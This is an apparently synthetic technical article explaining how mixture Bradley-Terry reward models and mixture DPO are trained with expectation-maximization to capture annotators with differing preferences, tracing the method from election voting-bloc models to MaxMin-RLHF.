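# Expectation-maximization training of mixture Bradley-Terry reward models and mixture DPO

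## Fitting one reward model to people who disagree

Mixture Bradley-Terry reward models and mixture DPO (direct preference optimization) are two related ways to train language models on the judgments of people who want different things. Developers commonly improve a chatbot by showing people two answers to the same request and asking which is better. Standard training treats every judgment as a noisy reading of one shared standard of quality. The mixture methods assume that the judges fall into K hidden groups, each with its own standard. The developer fits K models, one per group, and infers from the judgments alone which group each judge probably belongs to.

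### Comparisons and the Bradley-Terry model

An annotator is a person or program that judges which of two or more responses to a prompt is better. Each judgment is called a comparison. The simplest comparison consists of a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y_w$ ("win") and a rejected response $y_l$ ("lose"). A preference dataset is a list of comparisons. For InstructGPT, an early model trained this way, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to rank between four and nine responses to each prompt, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Some developers now use a program instead of people. For the models in the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), a judge model scored four responses to each prompt, and the best and worst became the pair.

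The Bradley-Terry model connects such choices to a numerical score. Ernst Zermelo introduced it in 1929, and Bradley and Terry formalized it in 1952, as Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, recount. It gives each response a reward $r(x,y)$ and makes the chance of winning depend on the difference:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

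Under the Bradley-Terry model, two responses with equal rewards are equally likely to be preferred. A response whose reward is higher by 1 is preferred with probability 0.73, and one whose reward is higher by 2.2 with probability 0.90. Adding the same constant to the rewards of all responses to a prompt doesn't change these probabilities, so a reward has meaning only relative to other responses to the same prompt. The formula follows from assuming that an annotator perceives each response's reward plus a Gumbel-distributed random error and picks the response that looks better, which implies that two annotators disagree only because their errors differ.

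The Plackett-Luce model extends the idea to three or more responses. The annotator picks a response $y$ as the best with probability proportional to $e^{r(x,y)}$, then picks the next best from the remaining responses in the same way, until all are ranked.

A reward model is a neural network $r_\phi$ that learns these scores. Developers usually start from a language model and replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number. They then choose the parameters $\phi$ under which the observed choices are most probable, which means minimizing the negative log-likelihood:

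$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\sum_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)} \log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big).$$

This loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily. A comparison adds 0.11 to the loss if the model gave the winner a probability of 0.9, but 2.30 if it gave the winner a probability of 0.1.

### Two routes to a trained model

A reward model only scores text. To get a chatbot out of it, developers train a policy, meaning a language model seen as a probability distribution $\pi(y\mid x)$ over responses to a prompt. The usual goal is a high expected reward with a penalty for straying from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, typically the same language model before preference training:

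$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over responses sampled from $\pi$. It is zero when the two distributions match and positive otherwise, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty on it. The penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate. The first route to this goal is reinforcement learning. The policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts probability toward the responses with high scores. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) describes the common algorithms, including PPO and GRPO.

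DPO, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced, is the second route. It skips both the separate reward model and the generation of new responses. The derivation starts from the fact that the goal above has an exact solution. Define

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ is the sum that makes the probabilities add to one. Substituting this into the objective turns it into $\beta\log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the second is largest when $\pi=\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

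$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

The first term on the right is the implicit reward: $\beta$ times the log ratio of the policy's probability of a response to the reference model's. Nobody can compute $Z(x)$, a sum over every possible response. But it is the same for both responses in a comparison, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only differences, so it cancels. What remains is a loss in the policy's own parameters $\theta$. With $s_\theta = \beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ for the implicit reward of the policy in training, it has the same shape as the reward model's loss:

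$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\sum_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)} \log\sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y_w) - s_\theta(x,y_l)\big).$$

Each training step raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, with larger updates for comparisons that the current implicit reward ranks incorrectly. Rafailov and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, every reward function has an equivalent in this form, up to a per-prompt constant that does not affect preference probabilities. DPO is therefore still a Bradley-Terry fit, and it has the same problems as any single Bradley-Terry model fitted to several kinds of annotator.

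### What one model learns from a split population

People do disagree for reasons other than error. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined individual judgments in two datasets of about 10,000 and 12,000 pairs, each pair judged by several people. Excluding pairs on which nobody felt strongly, annotators picked different winners in 39% of the first dataset and 24% of the second. In small hand-coded samples, more than three quarters of the disagreements involved such things as length, technical depth or an ambiguous request. These results are evidence against treating disagreement as mere noise, but they don't establish that annotators form distinct groups, which would require the same people to side together across many pairs. Standard reward models trained on these data predicted a clear winner on contested pairs almost as strongly as on agreed ones.

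A small example shows the mechanism. Suppose 70% of annotators prefer response A to response B with probability 0.9, and the other 30% prefer A with probability 0.2. The pooled rate is

$$0.7\times 0.9 + 0.3\times 0.2 = 0.69.$$

A single reward model with enough data will learn exactly this number. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) gives the general form, in which the loss is smallest when the model's probability equals the average of the groups' probabilities, weighted by group size. But 0.69 describes neither group, because the majority is much more likely than that to choose A, and the minority prefers B.

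The pooled rewards don't describe either group well. A's lead over B is 2.20 for the majority and −1.39 for the minority, a weighted average of 1.12. The pooled model gives A a lead of only 0.80, because the logistic function is curved and averaging probabilities therefore differs from averaging rewards. The next stage of training magnifies this lead. With $\beta = 0.1$, it multiplies the reference model's odds of producing A over B by $e^{8}$, or about 3,000. A 69% preference for A thus becomes a policy that almost always produces A over B, although the 30% of annotators in the minority would reject A 80% of the time.

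Chakraborty and colleagues saw something similar in a trained model. They built a dataset of film reviews in which a majority cared about positive sentiment and a minority about brevity. The model they trained on a single reward wrote very positive text and ignored brevity.

One reward model can match the pooled preference rate between two responses, but it generally cannot match all the pooled rates among three or more, because a mixture of Bradley-Terry models is not itself a Bradley-Terry model, as Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) proved in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, showed that fitting a single Bradley-Terry model amounts to using a voting rule called Borda count. The model ranks responses by their Borda score, the average probability that a response beats a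 randomly chosen alternative. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof for a model that can assign any reward to each response. At the minimum of the loss, the derivative with respect to each response's reward is zero, so the response's average predicted win rate equals its average actual win rate. The predicted rate rises with the reward, so ranking responses by reward gives the same order as ranking them by actual win rate. Shirali and colleagues extended the result to DPO.

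Some people defend Borda's rule because it favors broadly acceptable answers, which may be a reasonable compromise for a chatbot that must give everyone the same reply. But the rule can rank an answer first even when the alternatives have higher average rewards. Shirali and colleagues imagine three equally common types of reader. One strongly likes long summaries, one strongly likes short ones, and the third mildly prefers medium ones. Averaged over the three types, long and short summaries both earn a higher reward than medium ones, but medium beats either with a probability of about 50.3%, so the single model ranks it first. The ranking also depends on which alternatives are in the dataset. When the same researchers estimated rewards from 1,519 Pew survey questions, changing the mix of alternatives could reorder the answers in 306 of them.

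Pooling data from people who disagree need not do much damage. In an experiment with three simulated types of people who differed over response length, Shirali and colleagues found that an ordinary reward model trained on pooled data ordered 89.6% of test pairs as the average reward would, compared with 67.4% for DPO. But agreement with the average does not ensure that a model serves any one type well, and a developer who wants to know what each type prefers has to model the types explicitly.

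### The mixture likelihood

Suppose there are $K$ types, where a type is a hidden group of annotators who share a reward function. Type $k$ has reward function $r_k$ and makes up a share $\eta_k$ of the population, its mixture weight. The $n$ annotators each make $m$ comparisons. The probability of everything they chose is

$$L = \prod_{i=1}^{n}\; \sum_{k=1}^{K} \eta_k \prod_{j=1}^{m} \sigma\big(r_k(x_{ij}, y^w_{ij}) - r_k(x_{ij}, y^l_{ij})\big).$$

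The formula assumes that each annotator $i$ draws a type $z_i$ once, with probabilities $\eta_1,\dots,\eta_K$, and then makes all $m$ comparisons as a member of that type. The inner product is the probability of all of one annotator's choices if that annotator belongs to type $k$. The type is unknown, so the sum averages this probability over the $K$ types. The outer product runs over annotators, who choose independently of one another.

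The sum sits outside the inner product because a person does not change type between one comparison and the next. Take the two groups from the example and an annotator who faces three choices like the one between A and B. The mixture gives the probability of three votes for B as $0.7\times 0.1^3 + 0.3\times 0.8^3 = 0.154$. Moving the sum inside, so that each vote gets a freshly drawn type, gives $0.31^3 = 0.030$, about a fifth as much. People who vote consistently against the majority are rare if types change at every vote and fairly common if they persist, and this surplus of consistent dissenters is the trace that a hidden group leaves in the data. It also identifies the dissenters. A single vote for B raises the probability that the annotator belongs to the minority from 30% to 77%, and three raise it to 99.5%. The name for such a probability is a responsibility:

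$$\gamma_{ik} = P(z_i = k \mid \text{annotator } i\text{'s comparisons}).$$

*Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2024) applies this setup to language models and also states the assumption that the prompts an annotator sees do not depend on the annotator's type. This assumption is safe when developers assign prompts at random, but less safe when annotators write their own, because what people ask about may depend on their preferences.

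Data of this kind are unlabeled because each comparison identifies the annotator but not the annotator's type. One example is the Community Alignment dataset, presented in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) collected its 233,319 comparisons in five countries, with many conversations per annotator. They balanced the samples by age, gender and ethnicity, but demographic categories don't identify an annotator's type, since people of the same age and country may want different answers.

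Fully anonymous data lack even the identifier, so each comparison is treated separately. The likelihood is then a product over comparisons of a weighted sum over types, which is how Fang and colleagues state the Bradley-Terry mixture. In the running example, such data show only that A is preferred to B with an overall probability of 0.69. Two equal groups who prefer A with probabilities 0.90 and 0.48 would also produce this figure, so anonymity is a serious obstacle to finding types.

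The symbols below keep the same meaning throughout.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $x$; $y_w$, $y_l$ | prompt; preferred and rejected response |
| $i = 1,\dots,n$ | annotators |
| $j = 1,\dots,m$ | comparisons by one annotator ($m_i$ where the number varies) |
| $k = 1,\dots,K$; $z_i$ | types; the type of annotator $i$ |
| $\eta_k$ | mixture weight of type $k$ |
| $\gamma_{ik}$ | responsibility of type $k$ for annotator $i$ |
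| $r_k$, with parameters $\phi_k$ | reward model for type $k$ |
| $\pi_k$, with parameters $\theta_k$ | policy for type $k$ |
| $\pi_{\text{ref}}$; $\beta$ | reference model; strength of the KL penalty |
| $\sigma$ | logistic function |

For mixture DPO, the likelihood is the same, with the implicit reward $\beta\log(\pi_k/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ in place of $r_k$. Both mixtures are harder to fit than a single model because the types $z_i$ are hidden. If a developer knew them, the log-likelihood would split into $K$ separate sums, and each type's model could train on its own annotators' comparisons in the ordinary way. Without them, the log-likelihood contains logarithms of sums over $k$, which don't split, so every model's best parameters depend on all the others. The standard solution is expectation-maximization (EM), which alternates between computing the responsibilities and refitting the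 models.

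## Mixtures of ranking models and the EM algorithm, 1977 to 2023

*Maximum Likelihood from Incomplete Data via the EM Algorithm* (Dempster, Laird and Rubin, 1977) gave EM its name and general form. The algorithm treats anything hidden, such as an annotator's type, as missing data. It starts from a rough guess at the models and improves it round by round.

### The two steps and why they work

Let $p_{ik}$ be the probability that a member of type $k$ would make all of annotator $i$'s choices. The log of the mixture likelihood is

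$$\ell = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\sum_{k=1}^{K}\eta_k\,p_{ik}, \qquad p_{ik}=\prod_{j}\sigma\big(r_k(x_{ij},y^w_{ij})-r_k(x_{ij},y^l_{ij})\big).$$

The sum inside the logarithm is the obstacle, and EM avoids it by maximizing a lower bound instead. For each annotator, pick any positive numbers $q_{i1},\dots,q_{iK}$ that add up to one. Multiplying and dividing by them changes nothing, so

$$\log\sum_k \eta_k p_{ik} = \log\sum_k q_{ik}\,\frac{\eta_k p_{ik}}{q_{ik}} \;\ge\; \sum_k q_{ik}\log\frac{\eta_k p_{ik}}{q_{ik}}.$$

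The last step uses Jensen's inequality. Because the logarithm is concave, the log of an average is never smaller than the average of the logs. On the right-hand side, the sum is now outside the logarithm, so it can split into separate terms for each type.

The two sides are equal when the ratio $\eta_k p_{ik}/q_{ik}$ is the same for every type, because averaging identical numbers loses nothing. Since the $q_{ik}$ must add up to one, only one choice achieves this:

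$$q_{ik}=\gamma_{ik}=\frac{\eta_k\,p_{ik}}{\sum_{l}\eta_l\,p_{il}}.$$

By Bayes' rule, the bound is tight when $q_i$ equals the responsibilities $\gamma_i$. For any other $q_i$, the gap between the two sides is the KL divergence from $q_i$ to $\gamma_i$.

The E-step computes the responsibilities from the current models and mixture weights. The M-step then holds them fixed and maximizes the bound, which, apart from a constant, is

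$$\sum_k\Big(\sum_i\gamma_{ik}\Big)\log\eta_k \;+\; \sum_k\sum_i\gamma_{ik}\log p_{ik}.$$

The mixture weights appear only in the first part. Setting its derivative to zero, subject to the weights adding up to one, makes each weight proportional to the type's total responsibility:

$$\eta_k=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\gamma_{ik}.$$

A type's new share of the population is thus its average responsibility over annotators. The second part has one separate term per type. Maximizing it means fitting each type's reward model with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, except that every comparison by annotator $i$ counts with weight $\gamma_{ik}$:

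$$\mathcal{L}_k(\phi_k)=-\sum_i\gamma_{ik}\sum_j\log\sigma\big(r_{\phi_k}(x_{ij},y^w_{ij})-r_{\phi_k}(x_{ij},y^l_{ij})\big).$$

A round of EM cannot lower the likelihood. Write $\Theta$ for all the models and weights together and $B(\gamma,\Theta)$ for the bound summed over annotators, with the responsibilities from the old parameters. Then

$$\ell(\Theta_{\text{new}})\;\ge\;B(\gamma,\Theta_{\text{new}})\;\ge\;B(\gamma,\Theta_{\text{old}})\;=\;\ell(\Theta_{\text{old}}).$$

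The left inequality holds because the bound never exceeds the likelihood, and the middle one holds because the M-step maximized the bound. The equality on the right holds because the E-step made the bound equal to the likelihood at the old parameters.

Only the middle inequality involves the M-step, and it holds for any refit that raises the bound, even without a full maximization. Dempster and colleagues called such a procedure a generalized EM algorithm, proved the same result for it, and suggested it for problems where the full M-step is hard. A partial refit makes less progress per round because the new models are not the best ones for the current responsibilities.

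EM never lowers the likelihood, but it can stop before reaching the global maximum. It usually converges to a local optimum, and in unusual cases to a saddle point, which it can escape after a small random perturbation. The 1977 convergence analysis contained a flaw, which C. F. Jeff Wu corrected in 1983, according to the encyclopedia article *Expectation–maximization algorithm*. The inequality chain above doesn't depend on that analysis.

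EM converges more slowly when more information is missing. In a small genetics example with 197 animals, Dempster and colleagues started from an estimate of 0.5 and came within about 0.00000001 of the answer, 0.6268, in eight steps. Each step removed roughly 87% of the remaining error. In a mixture of annotators, the missing information is which type each annotator belongs to. EM converges quickly when the comparisons make most annotators' types clear, and can take many steps when most types remain uncertain.

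### One E-step by hand

Suppose there are two types with equal mixture weights, and an annotator makes three choices. Under type 1's current reward model these choices have probabilities 0.8, 0.8 and 0.4. Under type 2's they have probabilities 0.3, 0.3 and 0.7. The products are

$$p_{i1}=0.8\times0.8\times0.4=0.256,\qquad p_{i2}=0.3\times0.3\times0.7=0.063.$$

The equal weights cancel, so the responsibility of type 1 is $0.256/(0.256+0.063)=0.256/0.319\approx0.80$, and that of type 2 is about 0.20. The first two choices are evidence for type 1, and the third is weaker evidence for type 2. The responsibilities also depend on the mixture weights. If type 1 made up only a fifth of the population, its responsibility for the same three choices would be 0.50.

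In the M-step, all three comparisons enter both types' losses. Each adds $-\log$ of its probability, multiplied by the annotator's responsibility:

| Choice | Probability, type 1 | Probability, type 2 | Added to type 1's loss | Added to type 2's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.80 × 0.22 = 0.18 | 0.20 × 1.20 = 0.24 |
| Second | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.80 × 0.22 = 0.18 | 0.20 × 1.20 = 0.24 |
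| Third | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.80 × 0.92 = 0.74 | 0.20 × 0.36 = 0.07 |

The third choice looks more like type 2, but it counts four times as heavily in type 1's training as in type 2's because the weight is assigned to the annotator, who is probably of type 1. It also contributes the most to the loss of type 1's model, which predicted it worst. If the three comparisons were anonymous, each would have its own responsibility. The third would then count toward type 1 with a weight of only $0.4/1.1\approx0.36$ and would affect type 1's model much less. When the mixture weights are updated, the annotator adds 0.80 to type 1's total and 0.20 to type 2's.

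### Voting blocs and the surrogate function

Statisticians were fitting mixtures with EM before the method had that name. Dempster and colleagues credit Hasselblad, Day and Wolfe, who proposed it for various mixtures between 1966 and 1970, mostly independently. Hasselblad reported that the likelihood always rose in practice, but none of the three proved that it must. Baum and colleagues published the key inequality for a special case in 1970, apparently without seeing how general it was.

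Irish elections were a natural place to apply the method to preferences, because voters rank the candidates and people with similar politics tend to rank them similarly. Gormley and Murphy (2008), in *Exploring Voting Blocs Within the Irish Electorate*, fitted mixtures of Plackett-Luce models to eight polls from the 1997 presidential campaign, with each mixture component representing a voting bloc. A ballot that ranks all five candidates records four successive choices by one person, so it provides some of the information that several comparisons by one annotator would.

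Their E-step is the one derived above, with the probability of a ballot in place of $p_{ik}$, and their mixture weights have the same closed form. The rest of the M-step is harder. In bloc $k$, let candidate $j$ have support $v_{kj}$, which is the exponential of a reward. A voter who has already ranked some candidates picks $j$ from the remaining set $A$ with log-probability

$$\log v_{kj}-\log\sum_{l\in A}v_{kl}.$$

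The second term ties the support of every remaining candidate to that of all the others, and setting the derivatives to zero gives equations with no closed solution. Gormley and Murphy therefore replaced the term with a simpler surrogate. If $S$ is the sum inside the logarithm and $\bar S$ its value at the current estimates, then

$$-\log S\;\ge\;-\log\bar S+1-\frac{S}{\bar S},$$

with equality at $S=\bar S$. The right-hand side is linear in the supports, so each candidate's support can be solved for separately. For the plain Plackett-Luce model the update works out to

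$$v_{kj}^{\text{new}}=v_{kj}\times\frac{\text{times voters chose } j}{\text{times the current supports predict}},$$

where each voter counts in proportion to the responsibility of bloc $k$. If the voters in a bloc chose a candidate 100 times and the current supports predict 80, the candidate's support rises by a quarter.

The surrogate applies EM's approach within the M-step. It lies below the function it replaces and equals it at the current estimates, so raising the surrogate from there also raises the function. One such update improves the M-step's objective without maximizing it, which makes the procedure a generalized EM algorithm. This technique, called minorization-maximization (MM), was already familiar from ordinary paired comparisons. *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models* (Hunter, 2004) used it to fit a wide class of Bradley-Terry models and gave conditions under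 which the algorithms converge to the unique maximum-likelihood estimate. In a mixture, the estimate can be unique for the weighted refit of one type, but not for the likelihood as a whole.

The number of blocs in the fitted mixture grew during the campaign, from one in each of the two September polls to four in the exit poll on October 30. In the exit poll, 23% of voters belonged to a bloc that gave Mary Banotti a first-preference probability of 0.81, and 27% to one that gave Mary McAleese 0.83. Another 36% leaned toward McAleese with Banotti behind, and the remaining 14% favored Rosemary Scallon. Differences between the polls may explain part of this growth, since the exit poll had more than twice as many respondents as the earlier polls and encouraged them to rank everyone. They can't be the whole explanation, because two ordinary polls in the preceding week also showed four blocs. In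 both, one of the four was a "noise" bloc that ranked candidates at random. Gormley and Murphy included this option so that the mixture would not need an extra bloc just to fit a few erratic voters.

They also fitted Benter's model, a variant of Plackett-Luce in which later choices can be less careful than earlier ones. It raises the supports to a power at each rank, where 1 means that the choice follows the supports fully and 0 means that it is random. In the Dublin West constituency in 2002, with nearly 30,000 ballots and nine candidates, a single Benter model estimated this power at 0.94 for voters' sixth and seventh choices, which implies that they were almost as careful as the first. The preferred mixture, with fifteen blocs, estimated 0.41 and 0.28, and its estimates declined steadily down the ballot. So ignoring the blocs distorted the estimates of both what voters want and how carefully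 they choose. Many of the fifteen blocs make political sense. For instance, two overwhelmingly backed Fianna Fáil and differed mainly in whether their next choice went to the party's coalition partner. But the researchers interpreted the blocs after fitting the model, and no record of the voters' actual allegiances existed to check those interpretations against.

### Priors and the number of types

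Bayesian versions add a prior distribution over the supports and weights. Dempster and colleagues had already noted that EM can find the most probable parameters under a prior if the M-step adds the log of the prior to its objective. Mollica and Tardella (2015), in *Bayesian Plackett-Luce Mixture Models for Partially Ranked Data*, worked this out for rankings. With a Dirichlet prior whose parameters are $a_1,\dots,a_K$, the mixture weights become

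$$\eta_k=\frac{a_k-1+\sum_i\gamma_{ik}}{\sum_l a_l-K+n}.$$

Setting every $a_k$ to 2 has the same effect as adding one imaginary annotator of each type, which keeps every type's mixture weight above zero. With flat priors, the algorithm reduces to one that Gormley and Murphy published in 2006.

Mollica and Tardella also used Gibbs sampling, which shows how uncertain the estimates are by drawing many plausible sets of parameters instead of returning only the best one. Because the numbering of types is arbitrary, type 1 and type 2 can swap partway through the sampling, and averaging over the draws would then blend them. The researchers relabeled the draws afterwards to undo such swaps.

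The user still has to choose $K$, and the data often don't determine it. A common criterion is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which rewards fit and penalizes extra parameters. Gormley and Murphy preferred it to testing on held-out ballots, which invariably favored the largest number of blocs they tried. But BIC can miss groups. In a survey of 435 car buyers who ranked six features, BIC selected one group, while several other criteria selected two. The larger group (71%) cared most about the car's looks, and the smaller (29%) cared most about price.

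Simulations suggest that BIC often selects too few groups. Mollica and Tardella generated sets of 1,000 rankings of six items from four groups and removed the lower ranks from some of them. BIC selected the right number of groups in 66% of the sets, and one version of the deviance information criterion (DIC), a Bayesian alternative, did so in 81%. When 70% of the rankings were incomplete, the figures fell to 55% and 72%. For 15,449 ballots from the American Psychological Association's 1980 election, BIC selected five groups, DIC selected ten, and a method that doesn't fix the number in advance selected 86. Since methods can disagree this much even with thousands of ballots, a fitted $K$ is better read as a level of detail than as a count of the kinds of people in the population.

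EM remained in use for ranking mixtures up to the language-model era. *Efficient and Accurate Learning of Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models* (2023) paired it with a spectral method for choosing the starting point.

### From ranked items to reward functions

The election models estimate one number per candidate in each bloc, so they can't score a candidate who wasn't on the ballot. A reward function can score new items because it computes each score from the item's features. Mixtures of reward functions first appeared in work on inverse reinforcement learning, which infers someone's goals from their actions.

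Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues (2011), in *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions*, considered recorded trajectories, or sequences of situations and actions, from people with different, unlabeled goals. A driver may be trying to get home safely one day and rushing to a meeting the next. Each goal has its own reward function, a weighted sum of known features such as speed and collisions. If people usually but not always pick the better action, each reward function gives every action a probability, and a trajectory's probability is the product of its actions' probabilities. The structure matches the annotator mixture, with trajectories in place of annotators and actions in place of comparisons.

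The E-step therefore uses the same Bayes' rule calculation. For the M-step, the researchers ran gradient ascent on each reward function's weights, scaling each trajectory's contribution by its responsibility. They also showed that other inverse reinforcement learning methods could perform the M-step, though likelihood-maximizing methods worked best in their driving test.

In a small grid world, one simulated expert avoided puddles on the way to a goal and another walked straight through them. EM sorted all 12 trajectories correctly and divided the ambiguous ones between clusters. The researchers had set $K$, the number of clusters, to 5, and EM produced two distinct policies and three copies. Too large a $K$ did no harm here, but the copies split the responsibility for the same behavior, so someone has to identify them and add their responsibilities together.

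The same work gave a rule for serving a new person whose type is uncertain, which is to compute the responsibilities from the person's first few actions, average the reward functions with those weights, and act to maximize the average. This is optimal for expected reward because the value of a policy is linear in the reward function. In a driving simulator with four styles, from cautious to deliberately destructive, the approach did better than pooling all the demonstrations or learning from the new driver alone. The test was modest, because one person imitated all four styles and the evaluation covered only one of them. A decade later, *LiMIIRL* (Snoswell, Singh and Ye, 2021) described EM as the popular framework for the problem.

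*Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings* (Myers, Bıyık and colleagues, 2021) applied the idea to stated preferences. People ranked six robot trajectories at a time, and the model was a mixture of Plackett-Luce models with a linear reward for each type. The researchers deliberately didn't give the learning algorithm the annotators' identities, arguing that one person can want different things at different times, so grouping data by person may also mislead. Without those identities, each ranking had to provide more information by itself. The researchers used six items based on identifiability theory, because pairwise comparisons can fail to separate the types.

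They had only a few reward weights to learn, so they could sample from the full posterior distribution with the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm instead of using EM. They used the samples to choose the most informative next question. In simulations with 100 pairs of experts, the error of the two-type model fell as rankings came in, while the median error of a single reward function stayed roughly constant. In a study with 24 people and a simulated moon lander, choosing questions this way reduced the number of rankings needed by about 35% compared with random questions. This kind of sampling is impractical for the billions of weights in a language model, whereas EM needs only a way to improve each model on weighted data.

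### What a neural reward changes

When each $r_k$ is a neural network, the E-step and the update of the mixture weights stay the same. The networks score every comparison, and Bayes' rule converts the scores into responsibilities. The M-step update of $r_k$ no longer has a closed form, because the surrogate used for the election models relies on each candidate having a separate support, while in a network the same parameters determine the rewards of all responses. Each network is instead trained with ordinary gradient methods on $\mathcal{L}_k$, the reward-model loss with each comparison weighted by its annotator's responsibility.

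Training without the surrogate is not necessarily slower. Vojnovic, Yun and Zhou showed in *Convergence Rates of Gradient Descent and MM Algorithms for Bradley-Terry Models* (2020) that, for Bradley-Terry models with one reward per item, gradient descent and MM converge at the same rate up to a constant factor if gradient descent uses the best fixed step size.

There is also a close link between gradient training and the original likelihood. Differentiating one annotator's term with respect to the parameters of type $k$ gives

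$$\nabla_{\phi_k}\log\sum_l\eta_l\,p_{il}=\frac{\eta_k\nabla_{\phi_k} p_{ik}}{\sum_l\eta_l\,p_{il}}=\gamma_{ik}\,\nabla_{\phi_k}\log p_{ik}.$$

Immediately after an E-step, a gradient step on the weighted loss is also a gradient step on the mixture likelihood. Recomputing the responsibilities before every step therefore amounts to plain gradient ascent on the likelihood. Training for a long time between E-steps is closer to classical EM and requires rescoring the data less often, but the responsibilities become out of date as the model changes.

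The guarantee is weaker in practice. Generalized EM allows partial training only if the refit raises the bound over the whole dataset. Neural networks usually train on small random batches, and a step that raises the bound on one batch can lower it on the rest. The weighted refit may also have local optima, which it doesn't have when the reward is linear. A developer can detect a fall in the log-likelihood by computing it over the full dataset after each round. A steady rise is only evidence of a better fit to the training comparisons, which a large network can achieve by memorizing them, so the likelihood of held-out comparisons needs checking too.

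## K reward models with each annotator assigned to one type, 2024

The simplest way to apply EM to neural reward models is to drop the fractional weights and assign each annotator entirely to the type that best explains their choices. Each reward model then trains only on its own annotators' choices. Two research groups published versions of this idea in the first half of 2024.

### The MaxMin-RLHF algorithm

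Chakraborty and colleagues fit K reward models and then train a single policy to maximize the reward of the worst-served type, a stage that Wang, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, criticize as costly and unstable. Their procedure for fitting the reward models has four steps:

1. Take the comparisons, each with its annotator's identifier, along with K pretrained reward models and a stopping criterion.
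2. For each annotator, compute the Bradley-Terry probability of every choice under each reward model and multiply the probabilities together. Assign the annotator to the model with the highest product.
3. Retrain each reward model with the ordinary loss on the comparisons of its assigned annotators.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the stopping criterion is met.

In the notation used so far, step 2 sets $z_i=\arg\max_k\, p_{ik}$.

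Chakraborty and colleagues call this an EM algorithm, but it uses hard assignment. For the earlier annotator whose three choices gave responsibilities of 0.80 and 0.20, soft assignment trains both models, whereas hard assignment trains only type 1's model, at full weight.

The rule also leaves out the mixture weights. Bayes' rule would compare $\eta_k p_{ik}$ across types, but step 2 compares only $p_{ik}$, which treats all types as equally common. If type 1 made up only a tenth of the population, its responsibility for the same three choices would be 0.31, so type 2 would be the better guess, but step 2 would still choose type 1.

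### Testing the clusters

Chakraborty and colleagues tested whether the procedure could recover known groups. GPT-4 simulated each annotator by following one of two opposed instructions. In one dataset, half of the annotators preferred responses that an elementary school student could easily understand, and the other half preferred responses that only a PhD student in the field could understand. The other two datasets contrasted concise with very informative responses, and friendly with unfriendly ones. Each test had 30 training annotators per group. The researchers built the reward models on the language model Tulu2-7B and set K to 2. After the fourth iteration, every annotator was in the right cluster.

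This is an easy case. The two groups want nearly opposite things, so most choices on which they differ are strong evidence of an annotator's type. Everyone in a group follows the same instruction, whereas real people who broadly agree still differ in detail. The researchers also gave the algorithm the true number of types, and leaving out the mixture weights did no harm because the two groups were the same size.

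The method is motivated by cases where one group is heavily outnumbered, but the clustering test used groups of equal size. In the same work, a single reward model predicted the PhD-level group's choices with 70% accuracy when the two groups were equally large. When that group was outnumbered ten to one, accuracy fell to 42%, which is worse than guessing.

Even perfect clustering leaves a small group with little training data. In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) repeated the film-review experiment, in which a majority wants positive reviews and a minority wants short ones, with different minority shares. They assumed that everyone's group was known, so clustering errors played no part. The minority still had to make up about 20% of the population before MaxMin-RLHF served the two groups roughly equally well. They attribute this to each reward model learning only from its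 own group. The model's error bound is inversely proportional to the square root of that group's number of comparisons, so a group with a tenth as many comparisons has a bound about three times as large. To address this, *SharedRep-RLHF* proposes learning a common set of features from everyone's data and estimating only a few weights separately for each group.

### Clustering with shared features

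Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, had already combined clustering with shared features. In their model, a network turns each prompt and response into a list of $d$ features $\psi(x,y)$, and a type's reward is a weighted sum of them, $r_k(x,y)=w_k\cdot\psi(x,y)$. They first learn the features from all annotators together, giving each person an individual set of weights. They then freeze the features and look for the K sets of weights that maximize

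$$\sum_i\max_k\,\log p_{ik}.$$

The maximum inside the sum is the same hard assignment as in MaxMin-RLHF, again without mixture weights. Each cluster then gets its own policy.

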